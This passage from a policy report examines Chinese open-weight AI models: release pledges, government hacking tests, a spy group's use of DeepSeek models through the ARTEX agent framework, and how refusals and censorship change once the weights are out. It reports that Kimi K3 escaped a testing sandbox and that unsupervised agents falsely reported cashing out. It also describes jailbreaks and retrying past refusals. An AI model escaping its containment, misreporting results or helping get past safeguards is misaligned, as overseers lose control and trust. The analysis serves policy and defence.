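| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Probably, as a form of deployment | Each company must set and explain its own | The company | Optional | None | UK and Republic of Korea governments |
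| Moonshot's aim, 2026 | Yes | The best existing hacking ability | Presumably Moonshot | None mentioned | None mentioned | The Indian Express |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss test, 2025 | Yes | Not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models | OpenAI | None | None mentioned | Özcan and colleagues |

The Seoul commitments leave outside checks optional because companies only have to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". But companies are expected to set thresholds with input from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, which for Zhipu would be the Chinese government.

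### DeepSeek's release conditions

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has published a risk-management framework with conditions for future releases, including restrictions on releasing weights openly. The framework goes considerably further than the pledge DeepSeek signed in 2024. None of the other five big developers (Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai) is known to have published anything comparable.

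The step is also surprising because Liang Wenfeng reportedly assured investors that DeepSeek would likely keep its most advanced models open. The two positions are compatible if he expects those models to meet the conditions.

How much the framework constrains DeepSeek will depend on how dangerous a model has to be before the restrictions apply, and on whether the company tests models with their refusals removed. As of early December, DeepSeek was not known to have delayed or cancelled a release under the framework. The planned V4.1-Pro could be an early test. If DeepSeek publishes the model's weights together with the results that satisfied the framework's conditions, outsiders will be able to judge whether those conditions constrained the release.

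### Convergence with Western companies

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) argues that the Chinese commitments bring Chinese and Western developers closer together. He finds that the Chinese and Seoul texts contain the same promises on red-teaming, transparency and safety teams, sometimes in identical words, and he thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. By January 2025, most companies building powerful generative models had signed at least one of the two.

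Singer also thinks the Chinese pledge has more force than its wording suggests. The alliance behind it works under the guidance of the industry ministry. Proposals its working groups made in 2019 and 2020, along with an industry pledge, became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that ignored the AI Safety Commitments would face no written penalty, but it might annoy officials whose support it needs.

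Singer also notes differences between the two texts. The Chinese text goes further on data and infrastructure and includes the line on open source, while the Seoul text focuses on thresholds that companies should not cross. The two agree least on these thresholds, the promise that could stop a release. Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen them as too restrictive at a time when it wanted to show support for AI.

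Later events have given his argument mixed support. He wrote that Chinese companies would give the Seoul process new energy if more of them signed and published frameworks. Two more signed within days, but all three Chinese signatories then missed the deadline for a framework. Almost two years later, DeepSeek published a framework even though it had not signed in Seoul, which is better evidence of convergence than any of the signatures.

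Western companies do not set a very high standard for Chinese developers to converge on. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that Meta released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. They find no common standard for when to publish weights, so one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. They propose tiers, with stricter release conditions for more capable models.

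American companies have since promised more outside scrutiny. Six of them, including Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that calls for an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Neither version of the Chinese commitments provides for an auditor. But the accord is also voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, so it may be as hard to enforce as earlier pledges.

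The two sides have therefore come to agree on what a responsible company should discuss and, to some extent, on what it should test, but much less on when it should withhold a model. The texts are similar, as Singer says, but the critics are right that they are too general to settle a difficult case.

Suppose Z.ai, which signed both pledges, finishes a model that can break into an ordinary hospital's network after an afternoon of fine-tuning. Under the Chinese commitments, it would have to test the model, take "corresponding" measures and tell the public about the risks, but it could still publish the weights. The Seoul promise might forbid the release, but only if this ability crossed a threshold that Z.ai has never published. Under a test like OpenAI's, the decision would depend on whether hackers could already get the same help from another model. Nobody could show from either pledge that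 Z.ai had to keep the model closed, so the choice would be up to its managers.

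## How dangerous are the models already released?

In government tests in the summer of 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models were much worse at hacking than the best American models. But they were good enough for criminals and spies, who by October were using DeepSeek's models to attack hundreds of organisations. There is much less evidence on biological and chemical weapons, and it mostly concerns whether the models will answer dangerous questions, not whether the answers would work.

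### The joint test of Kimi K3

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They gave the model two kinds of hacking task (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Testers give a model one of these vulnerabilities and ask it to develop an attack. The benchmark records how far the model gets, from crashing the software to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose on the target machine and take it over.

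The other task, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

The table gives the results. Its exact ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A dash means these sources give no figure.

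| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench, tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, completed attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | – | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

The institutes chose GLM-5.2 for comparison because it had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June. Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the leading American models.

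The institutes concluded from K3's one complete attack that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. But the simulated network is easier to attack than most real ones. It has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route for the attacker to find. The results are also preliminary. Because of how K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their usual tests, so their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

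K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. An ordinary attacker who keeps meeting refusals from an American model would get less than its 76%, while one using K3 would get close to its full 32%, so the practical difference between the two is smaller than the difference in the table.

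K3 also got out of a test environment that AISI had developed and reached information outside it, the American firm Frontier Security told reporters for Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. K3 did not try to break into other companies' websites, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*.

### How many months behind?

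AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trail the best closed models by four to seven months. For each open model, AISI looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

Most of the evidence comes from 70 short security tasks. The easiest are suited to someone with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and the hardest to experts with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months before it.

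The estimate is too favorable to V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, one of AISI's network tests, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new, so on that test V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best. AISI regards its network tests as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer network tests. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may slightly underestimate them.

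The gap has been narrowing. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 trailed by six to ten months. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Eight months later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a whole network.

A gap of four to seven months and K3's ExploitBench scores, which were less than half those of the American models, can both be right because American models improved very quickly in spring 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from that April, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen since it began testing. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models from just before those jumps.

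If the gap between open and closed models stayed the same, open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its results can't be used to predict whether that will happen. But Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November and scored only a few points below Anthropic's closed model on one hacking benchmark, so the models people can download now are probably more capable than those tested in July.

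Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models in general were about four months behind. This is close to the lower end of AISI's range, but Epoch's measure combines many skills, so a model's strength in mathematics or ordinary programming can make up for weakness in hacking, while AISI tested only hacking. AISI's network tests also require a model to follow a plan through millions of tokens, which it can fail to do even if it knows how to carry out each step. The two estimates also cover different models, because Epoch made its estimate before GLM-5.2 came out in June.

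The gap matters mainly because it gives defenders time. Organisations with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before anyone can download a model with the same abilities and no effective safeguards. AISI estimates that they have about half a year at most, and many organisations take longer than that to replace an old system.

### What attackers did with DeepSeek

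In July 2026 a developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free program for testing the security of computer systems. The user supplies the AI model, and ARTEX gives it a set of hacking tools, a shared record of its findings, and a planner that divides the work among several agents, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The developer withdrew the program in October because attackers were using it, but copies still circulate.

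On 17 October, a Chinese espionage group that the American security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using ARTEX, mostly with a DeepSeek model. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms.

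CrowdStrike's own report confirms that the group was active inside nine organisations, where it installed a backdoor. The company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers got in. The group therefore compromised at least nine organisations, and 140 is an estimate of the total.

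The published accounts don't establish whether Vapor Panda downloaded DeepSeek's weights or paid for a hosted service. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says the group may have saved money by running models on its own systems, but offers no evidence that it did. The group's choice of ARTEX doesn't settle the question, because the program works with any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface, which people running their own models can also provide.

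How much blame belongs to open release depends on how Vapor Panda accessed the DeepSeek model. If the group used DeepSeek's own API, the attack would have been possible even if the weights had stayed private. If it used another host or its own copy, it relied on the open release, and DeepSeek could not have cut it off. Ding and Anderson write that open-weight models attract hackers because hackers can run them locally and change their settings. That is plausible in general, but it doesn't establish what Vapor Panda did. The case is good evidence that a DeepSeek model was useful to attackers, but it is only weak evidence that publishing the weights made the attack possible.

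#### What the model added

The model mainly added speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a person working manually typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, and that with ARTEX this could exceed 1,500. The agents tried to get in through websites, cloud services and mail systems at the same time, and switched to another route when one failed. CrowdStrike said in a report quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* that this probably lets one operator attack more targets at once than they could manually.

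The techniques were familiar, and a person still directed the work. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a file taken from the body's mail server in 2022. The file contained digital keys that the body had apparently never replaced, and the agent used them to pose as an administrator and read people's email. In one mailbox it found settings for the internal network, which it combined with another key that the operator said came from a 2024 leak. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* links the attack to a breach of the Greek foreign ministry, although CrowdStrike did not name the victim.

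An experienced hacker with the same keys could have done all this without AI, but would have had less time for the other 200 targets. The largest gap between Chinese and American models is in browser exploitation. K3 failed to complete the browser exploits on ExploitBench, but many real attacks, including ones like this, don't require them.

#### Why attackers choose DeepSeek

Check Point, an Israeli security company, found ten ARTEX installations whose operators had accidentally left their databases open to the internet. Chinese models dominated, and DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). Three of the ten had American models set up. Check Point saw safeguards interrupt the work only when an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

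The FBI reached a similar conclusion in a notice on 13 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the notice attributed the popularity of the Flash models to their balance of capabilities, their relatively low cost, and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Permission is hard for a model to verify, so safeguards against hacking are difficult for any developer to design. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, usually ones that involved taking a program apart to see how it works, but AISI got past these refusals by trying again a few times.

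A model's price matters as much as its permissiveness. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. In one criminal operation that Check Point studied, agents used about 36 billion tokens over two weeks to steal certificates that let people install iPhone apps outside Apple's store. Check Point estimated that this cost $700 to $1,500 at DeepSeek's prices, or 2 to 4 cents per million tokens. Vapor Panda's agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion, which would cost roughly $30 to $60 at the same rates.

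Chinese models are not essential to these attacks. The person who broke into South Korean financial institutions with ARTEX used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the main model but also ran Claude Code and Grok, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. Without DeepSeek, some attackers would have paid more and spent more time getting round refusals, and others would presumably have given up, though the available cases don't show how many would have done each. But one company's safeguards achieve little if a cheap and capable substitute has none, as the operator who switched away from Opus 5.5 illustrates.

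### Biological and chemical weapons

The best public test of a recent Chinese model measures only its willingness to help with harmful requests. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model almost always refused direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that a simple bypass got harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

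A harmful answer can still be wrong, incomplete or no better than a textbook. To find out whether K3.1 Pro makes a weapon easier to produce, researchers would have to compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine, and check how far each group gets with safe substitutes for the dangerous material. No such study of a leading Chinese open model is known. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its hacking results, and the companies' own documents contain too few safety results to settle the question.

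Tencent's Yao Shunyu said in November 2026 that models would "soon" have harmful biological abilities, which suggests he thought they did not have them yet. He is well placed to judge Tencent's models, but he was speaking about models in general and gave no test results.

Evidence about hacking is also a poor guide to biological risk because the work is different. A hacking agent can run a command, see at once whether it worked, and try again thousands of times for a few cents. Someone trying to grow a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may wait days to learn that a step failed. A model's advice removes only some of these obstacles.

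There are no known confirmed cases of someone using a Chinese open model to make a biological or chemical weapon, but such use could go undetected. CrowdStrike recovered the transcripts of Vapor Panda's attacks from computers connected to the internet, whereas a person who asks a downloaded model about toxins leaves no record with anyone else. The possible harm from such weapons is also much greater than from most cyberattacks, so even a small increase in the number of people able to cause it would matter.

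### Who can run the largest models?

Some people argue that publishing the weights of a very large model is not very dangerous because few people can run it. Webster notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Few criminals will spend that much on computers.

Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes of memory when each weight is stored in 4 bits, or half a byte, as developers often do to compress a model for use. It does not fit on a server with eight accelerators (specialised AI chips) of 141 gigabytes each, which has 1,128 gigabytes in total. Two such servers can hold it, with about 850 gigabytes left over for the text it is working on.

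The table applies the same arithmetic to other models. It counts only the chips needed to hold the weights, so a working system needs somewhat more.

| Model | Total parameters | Memory at 4 bits per weight | 141-gigabyte accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 6 |
| Hy4 | 770 billion | 385 GB | 3 |
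| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 276 GB | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1, or a good home graphics card |

Hardware keeps most individuals from running K3 at home. It is a much weaker obstacle for V4.1-Flash, the model attackers have preferred, because that model fits comfortably on one server. Webster's figure is also for full capacity, which a company needs to serve thousands of customers. An attacker needs to serve only one user and can accept slower answers.

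#### Rented machines and hosted models

Attackers can also rent the hardware. If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, two eight-chip servers would cost $48 an hour, or about $8,000 a week. An extortion gang or an intelligence service could afford that, though a teenager could not. The rental company knows who is paying if the customer has given a real name, but it doesn't normally see what the model is doing.

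Buying access to a model that someone else runs is cheaper still, and some attackers don't pay for it. Amazon's security researchers found ARTEX users who stole the digital keys to other people's AI accounts and used them to pay for further thefts, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

The cost of hardware still pushes many attackers towards hosted services, where the host can close their accounts if it looks for misuse. This defence is much weaker against well-funded groups, which can afford the hardware to run their own copy and have the most reason to avoid being watched.

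#### Smaller models and distillation

Almost anyone can run a small model, but small models are usually less capable. AISI's estimate covers only the two leading open models it tested, so it does not show how far behind a model like Qwen3.8-27B is at hacking. But small models have been improving quickly. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash less than five months after V4-Pro and rates it more highly, although it is about a third of the size.

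Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one's answers, can also reduce the hardware needed to run a capable model. An attacker could rent enough hardware to run K3 for a few weeks, record how it carries out hacking tasks, and use the records to improve a model that fits on a desktop computer. Only one person has to succeed, because others can then copy the small model.

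The small model will learn only what appears in the answers it imitates, however, and a small network has less room for rare knowledge. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also partly explain why K3 did so badly against the American models. If Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of American models that mostly refuse to write exploits, K3 would have had few good examples to copy. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Someone who distils K3 would face fewer refusals, but could not teach the small model the browser attacks that K3 itself never completed.

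#### Skill

Webster also argues that a dangerous attack needs skilled people, which is a stronger argument than the one about hardware. When Anthropic announced that Mythos could find serious flaws in widely used software, a team of security experts with a great deal of computing power had been working with the model. Criminals who download a similar model would not necessarily have such a team.

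ARTEX organises the work of an attack, which makes up for some of the skill an attacker lacks. The FBI warns that people with little technical expertise can now run complex attacks. Rohit Nambiar, who helped write Google's report on ARTEX, described the activity it covers as unsophisticated attackers "firing into the sky to see what would happen". He said Google had no evidence of hacking without any human involvement.

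The results so far suggest that an operator's skill still matters. One of the operators whose databases Check Point found had told agents to steal cryptocurrency and then left them unsupervised. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages while pursuing 292 objectives and found serious weaknesses, including exposed databases. Some reported that they had cashed out, based on a website's reply of "success", but the attacker's wallet was empty. Vapor Panda, which CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021, got into government networks using the same program with an experienced operator who stepped in at decision points.

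## What happens to censorship and refusals once others have the weights?

When DeepSeek's chatbot declines to answer a question, the refusal may come from the model itself or from a separate filter on DeepSeek's servers. A downloaded copy of the model includes its trained refusals and built-in political censorship, but not the filter. Whoever downloads it can retrain it to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests or to help with crimes.

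### Where a refusal comes from

Three layers of control determine what people can get from a chatbot. Training makes the model tend to refuse some requests and slant some answers. The developer can also run a filter that checks conversations on its own service. Whoever hosts the model can add further rules, such as terms of use, another filter, or closing the accounts of people who misuse it. Only the trained behaviour is contained in the weights. DeepSeek is both developer and host when people use its website, but when MWS Cloud runs a DeepSeek model in Russia, MWS Cloud sets the rules and DeepSeek's filter does not apply.

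DeepSeek's paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the company's filter, which it calls a risk control system. After each exchange, the system compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with a list of safety standards, and withdraws the answer if the review finds a violation.

The standards forbid help with weapons, drugs, hacking and fraud. They also require answers to comply with local policies and forbid instructions for bypassing network restrictions. In China, that presumably covers ways to reach blocked foreign websites. The same filter can therefore enforce both safety and political rules.

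The weights also contain political censorship. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a downloadable version of R1 with 70 billion parameters. Their program gets a model to name sensitive topics, checks whether it refuses requests about each one, and uses the results to look for more. They found that the model censored criticism of the Chinese Communist Party.

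DeepSeek had made this version by training Meta's Llama on 800,000 examples generated with R1. Meta had no obvious reason to suppress criticism of the party, so the censorship presumably came from R1's examples. A developer can therefore bring Chinese censorship into an American model without intending to.

Rager and colleagues also noticed that the model often ended its written reasoning immediately after starting it. It did so in nearly every refusal, but also in some long answers that followed the official Chinese position. A test that only counts refusals would miss those answers.

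### DeepSeek's results with and without the filter

DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, covering discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethical problems. It asked the questions directly, then combined them with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) from the 2,232 it had collected. DeepSeek used an OpenAI model to judge the answers and says the model's judgements agreed with human ones more than 95% of the time in a sample.

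| Result | R1 alone | R1 with filter | V3 alone | V3 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, direct questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 17.6% | 5.3% |
| Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% | 36.4% | 2.3% |
| Rejected, direct questions | 5.6% | 27.3% | 8.1% | 25.4% |
| Rejected, jailbreaks | 1.9% | 87.3% | 8.9% | 46.5% |

The filter helps most against jailbreaks, where it cut R1's unsafe answers from 85.9% to 4.3%. Anyone who downloads R1 and runs it without a filter has the version that answered 85.9% of jailbreaks unsafely. With the filter, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to direct questions, probably because many jailbreaks contain obviously suspicious wording.

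R1 and V3 were trained from the same base model, but R1 on its own gave unsafe answers to jailbreaks more than twice as often as V3. The difference must come from DeepSeek's later training. Two models from one company can therefore offer very different protection after release, even if both appear safe on the company's website.

On HarmBench, a public safety test, R1's score fell from 89.3% with the filter to 35.0% without it. Answers counted as unsafe are not necessarily dangerous. DeepSeek says R1 did badly on the test's questions about intellectual property, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World".

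American models usually come with their developers' filters, so comparisons with them need care. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini, but suggested that OpenAI's policy check, which catches some unsafe requests, may have played an important part. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the two models' trained behaviour than it seems, but it is still relevant to someone choosing between OpenAI's service and an unfiltered copy of R1.

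### Advice to deployers and a test of the website

DeepSeek recommends that developers who offer R1 as a service install a risk control system like its own, and says they can adapt its standards. It also published the review instructions, so a small company can copy most of the work. A host in Paris, for example, could keep the rules on weapons and replace the rules on local policies with French ones.

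This advice is useful to a host that wants to prevent misuse, but R1's MIT licence doesn't require anyone to follow it. A fraudster running a private copy has no reason to install a filter. The advice also came late, since the safety report includes scores that DeepSeek recorded in April 2025, about three months after it released the weights.

DeepSeek's own filter may be easier to get past than the 4.3% figure suggests. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, tested R1 on DeepSeek's website in late 2025, presumably with the filter active. It reports easily obtaining accurate instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and several explosives, but does not explain how it checked their accuracy.

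The two results are compatible. DeepSeek averaged its results over thousands of jailbreaks, while an attacker needs only one that works. The filter also sends an exchange to V3 for review only if it matches a keyword, so an unusual request might never be reviewed. But China Media Project doesn't say how many of its attempts failed, so we can't calculate a failure rate to compare with DeepSeek's. It also got similar instructions from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, whose weights are not public, so keeping a model closed does not help much if its developer runs a weak filter.

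OpenAI terminated the group's accounts after the group tried just one of the same prompts. A host can terminate accounts even when its filter has missed something.

FAR.AI, an American AI safety organisation, reports in *Security Stress Test* that a publicly known jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 also worked unchanged on the newer V4-Pro. Some users can therefore get past the refusals without modifying the weights.

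### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a modified version of R1 in February 2025 and named it R1 1776, after the year of American independence. Perplexity's team said it could not use R1's reasoning abilities without first reducing the model's bias and censorship, according to eWeek. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of a financial analyst who wants to know how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's share price. A model that avoids the subject of Taiwan would not help much with that question.

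Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained R1 with 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, according to *R1dacted* (2025).

Perplexity tested R1 1776 on a separate set of more than 1,000 examples on sensitive subjects. Human reviewers and AI models judged how often it evaded a question or gave an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity says on the model's Hugging Face page, *R1 1776*, that the model was fully "uncensored" and performed about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning tests.

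A fixed set of questions can only reveal censorship on subjects its writers thought of. Rager and colleagues used their program to search for forbidden topics in the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. They found no political censorship when the model ran at full precision. But a version compressed to 8 bits per weight again refused to discuss topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party.

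Storing each weight less precisely does not normally add political opinions, so Perplexity's retraining probably suppressed the censorship without fully erasing it. Ordinary users often download compressed models, and Perplexity's results may not hold for all 12 compressed versions listed on R1 1776's Hugging Face page.

Perplexity's page includes no test of whether the model still refused dangerous requests. Rager and colleagues provide some evidence. In their comparison, the Perplexity model still refused requests about cybersecurity, human trafficking, harassment and fraud. It answered requests about drugs that DeepSeek's version refused, but the original Llama also answered them.

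So Perplexity apparently removed most of the political censorship without removing refusals in general, but the evidence is limited. Rager and colleagues made a handful of requests about each topic and counted the topic as refused if the model declined at least half of them, so their results do not show how easily a determined user could get an answer. Their comparison also covers only the smaller version, not the full 671-billion-parameter model.

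### Multiverse Computing's R1 Slim

The Spanish company Multiverse Computing built DeepSeek R1 Slim to reduce the cost of running R1 and to remove its political censorship. Multiverse Computing's *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025) says the company cut more than 300 billion of R1's 671 billion parameters, including those that held political restrictions, then trained the model further to restore its accuracy.

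Multiverse reports only minimal losses on six benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, common sense, reading and school mathematics. It also says extensive tests found no remaining censorship, but it shows a pair of example answers instead of a score. No independent test of R1 Slim is known. Perplexity at least described its test set, but outside researchers still found censorship in a compressed version of its model. R1 Slim is also compressed, so it should undergo the same kind of test.

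Multiverse also says it did not alter R1's safety systems and that "core safety filters" remain intact. This can't refer to DeepSeek's risk control system, which runs on DeepSeek's servers and was not released with the weights. If Multiverse means the trained refusals, it has not published evidence that they survived. None of its six benchmarks measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and removing almost half of a model's parameters could change its behaviour in unintended ways.

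Multiverse has set up an ethics and safety committee with outside advisers to review its methods. It sells access to R1 Slim through its own API and Amazon's marketplace, so it could also put a filter around the service it runs. Its announcement lists no other way to get the model, whereas customers can download R1 1776 and test it as thoroughly as they like.

### How common "uncensored" models are

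Perplexity and Multiverse use "uncensored" to mean free of Chinese political restrictions. On model-sharing sites, the word more often means that someone has tried to remove all of a model's refusals. This takes little money or expertise, as Özcan and colleagues point out, and people with no technical skill can download someone else's modified version.

Multiverse's and Perplexity's models are two among thousands of uncensored models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 Hugging Face pages associated with removing safety guardrails, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were for original uncensored models and 8,164 were for compressed copies of them. The rest were for malicious datasets and mixtures of several models.

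Chinese models were the starting point for 38% of the pages and Western models for 57%. The Chinese share of new pages rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 80% of the pages based on Chinese models. 10a Labs thinks people choose Qwen mainly because it is popular, not because it is Chinese.

Many uncensored models are modified versions of Western models such as Meta's Llama, which don't have Beijing's censorship built in, so the people who modify them must want something else. Removing political censorship may be a good reason to modify R1, but it can't be the main reason for most uncensored models.

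An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), counted 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. The site had marked only 16.52% of the uncensored models as unsuitable for some audiences. The two studies' totals can't be compared to measure growth, because the studies used different definitions and periods. The earlier study's definition was evidently broader, since its most downloaded entry, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a French company's original release and not a modified copy.

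Neither count measures how much harm these models do. 10a Labs searched by keyword, used an AI model to sort the results, and counted pages, so one model can appear many times. About 41% of the entries were for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a laptop and are far less capable than Kimi K3 or V4-Pro. But neither study would count a large model that a criminal modified for private use, because the criminal would have no reason to upload it.

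10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used uncensored models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as those built for hacking or fraud, and the other 75% as ambiguous. The ambiguous group included general chatbots and document-processing tools, many of which are probably harmless.

Removing an uncensored model from its original page often achieves little, because these models had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, usually on other people's accounts and sometimes on other sites.

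### The case for and against modification

The case for modifying Chinese models is strongest for political censorship. A journalist, historian or investor needs accurate answers about Taiwan and the Communist Party, and DeepSeek has little freedom to provide them. With the weights, these users don't have to rely on DeepSeek to change the model. Outside researchers can also look for hidden censorship, as Rager and colleagues did. They might have found it through an API, but if the developer had served only the original model, they could not have tested the compressed version.

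Some refusals unrelated to politics also get in the way of legitimate work. Security staff need help testing their own networks, doctors ask about poisons, and novelists write about murder. A hospital that knows who its users are could reasonably run a model that refuses less and control who has access to it.

Modification can also add refusals. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) describes versions of R1 retrained to recognise harmful requests more reliably. In one example, when asked about ways of executing a person, DeepSeek's version listed historical and current methods, while the retrained version refused. The example also shows how far people disagree about safety, because a student writing about capital punishment might reasonably prefer DeepSeek's answer.

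The main argument against modification is that once a skilled person uploads an uncensored model, anyone can use it, including people with bad intentions who could not have made it themselves. A standards body under China's internet regulator has similarly warned that open release makes repairs harder and makes it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", according to Open Source For You's *R1 And Qwen2.5 Models Susceptible To Malicious Jailbreaks, Says DeepSeek*.

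The risk added by an uncensored copy depends on how well the original model refused. R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreaks before anyone had modified it, so removing its remaining refusals mostly makes criminal use more convenient. Removing refusals would matter more in a model that resisted jailbreaks well, which means that as developers improve refusals, other people gain more by removing them. More durable safeguards would have to keep working after someone retrained the model.

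Judging by R1 1776, people can remove political censorship and leave most safety refusals in place, so an uncensored Chinese model is not necessarily a criminal tool. A company that publishes one should test dangerous requests before and after its changes and report both results, which neither Perplexity nor Multiverse did. But DeepSeek can't release weights that let Perplexity remove political censorship without also letting a fraudster remove safety refusals.

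DeepSeek could reduce demand for modified versions of its models by leaving political censorship out of the weights and enforcing it only through the filter on its Chinese service. Journalists and investors abroad would then have less reason to look for an uncensored copy, and fewer of them would end up with one that had also lost its safety refusals. But Chinese regulators might not accept this, and people who want the safety refusals removed would still seek modified versions.

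## Which safety measures can last after release?

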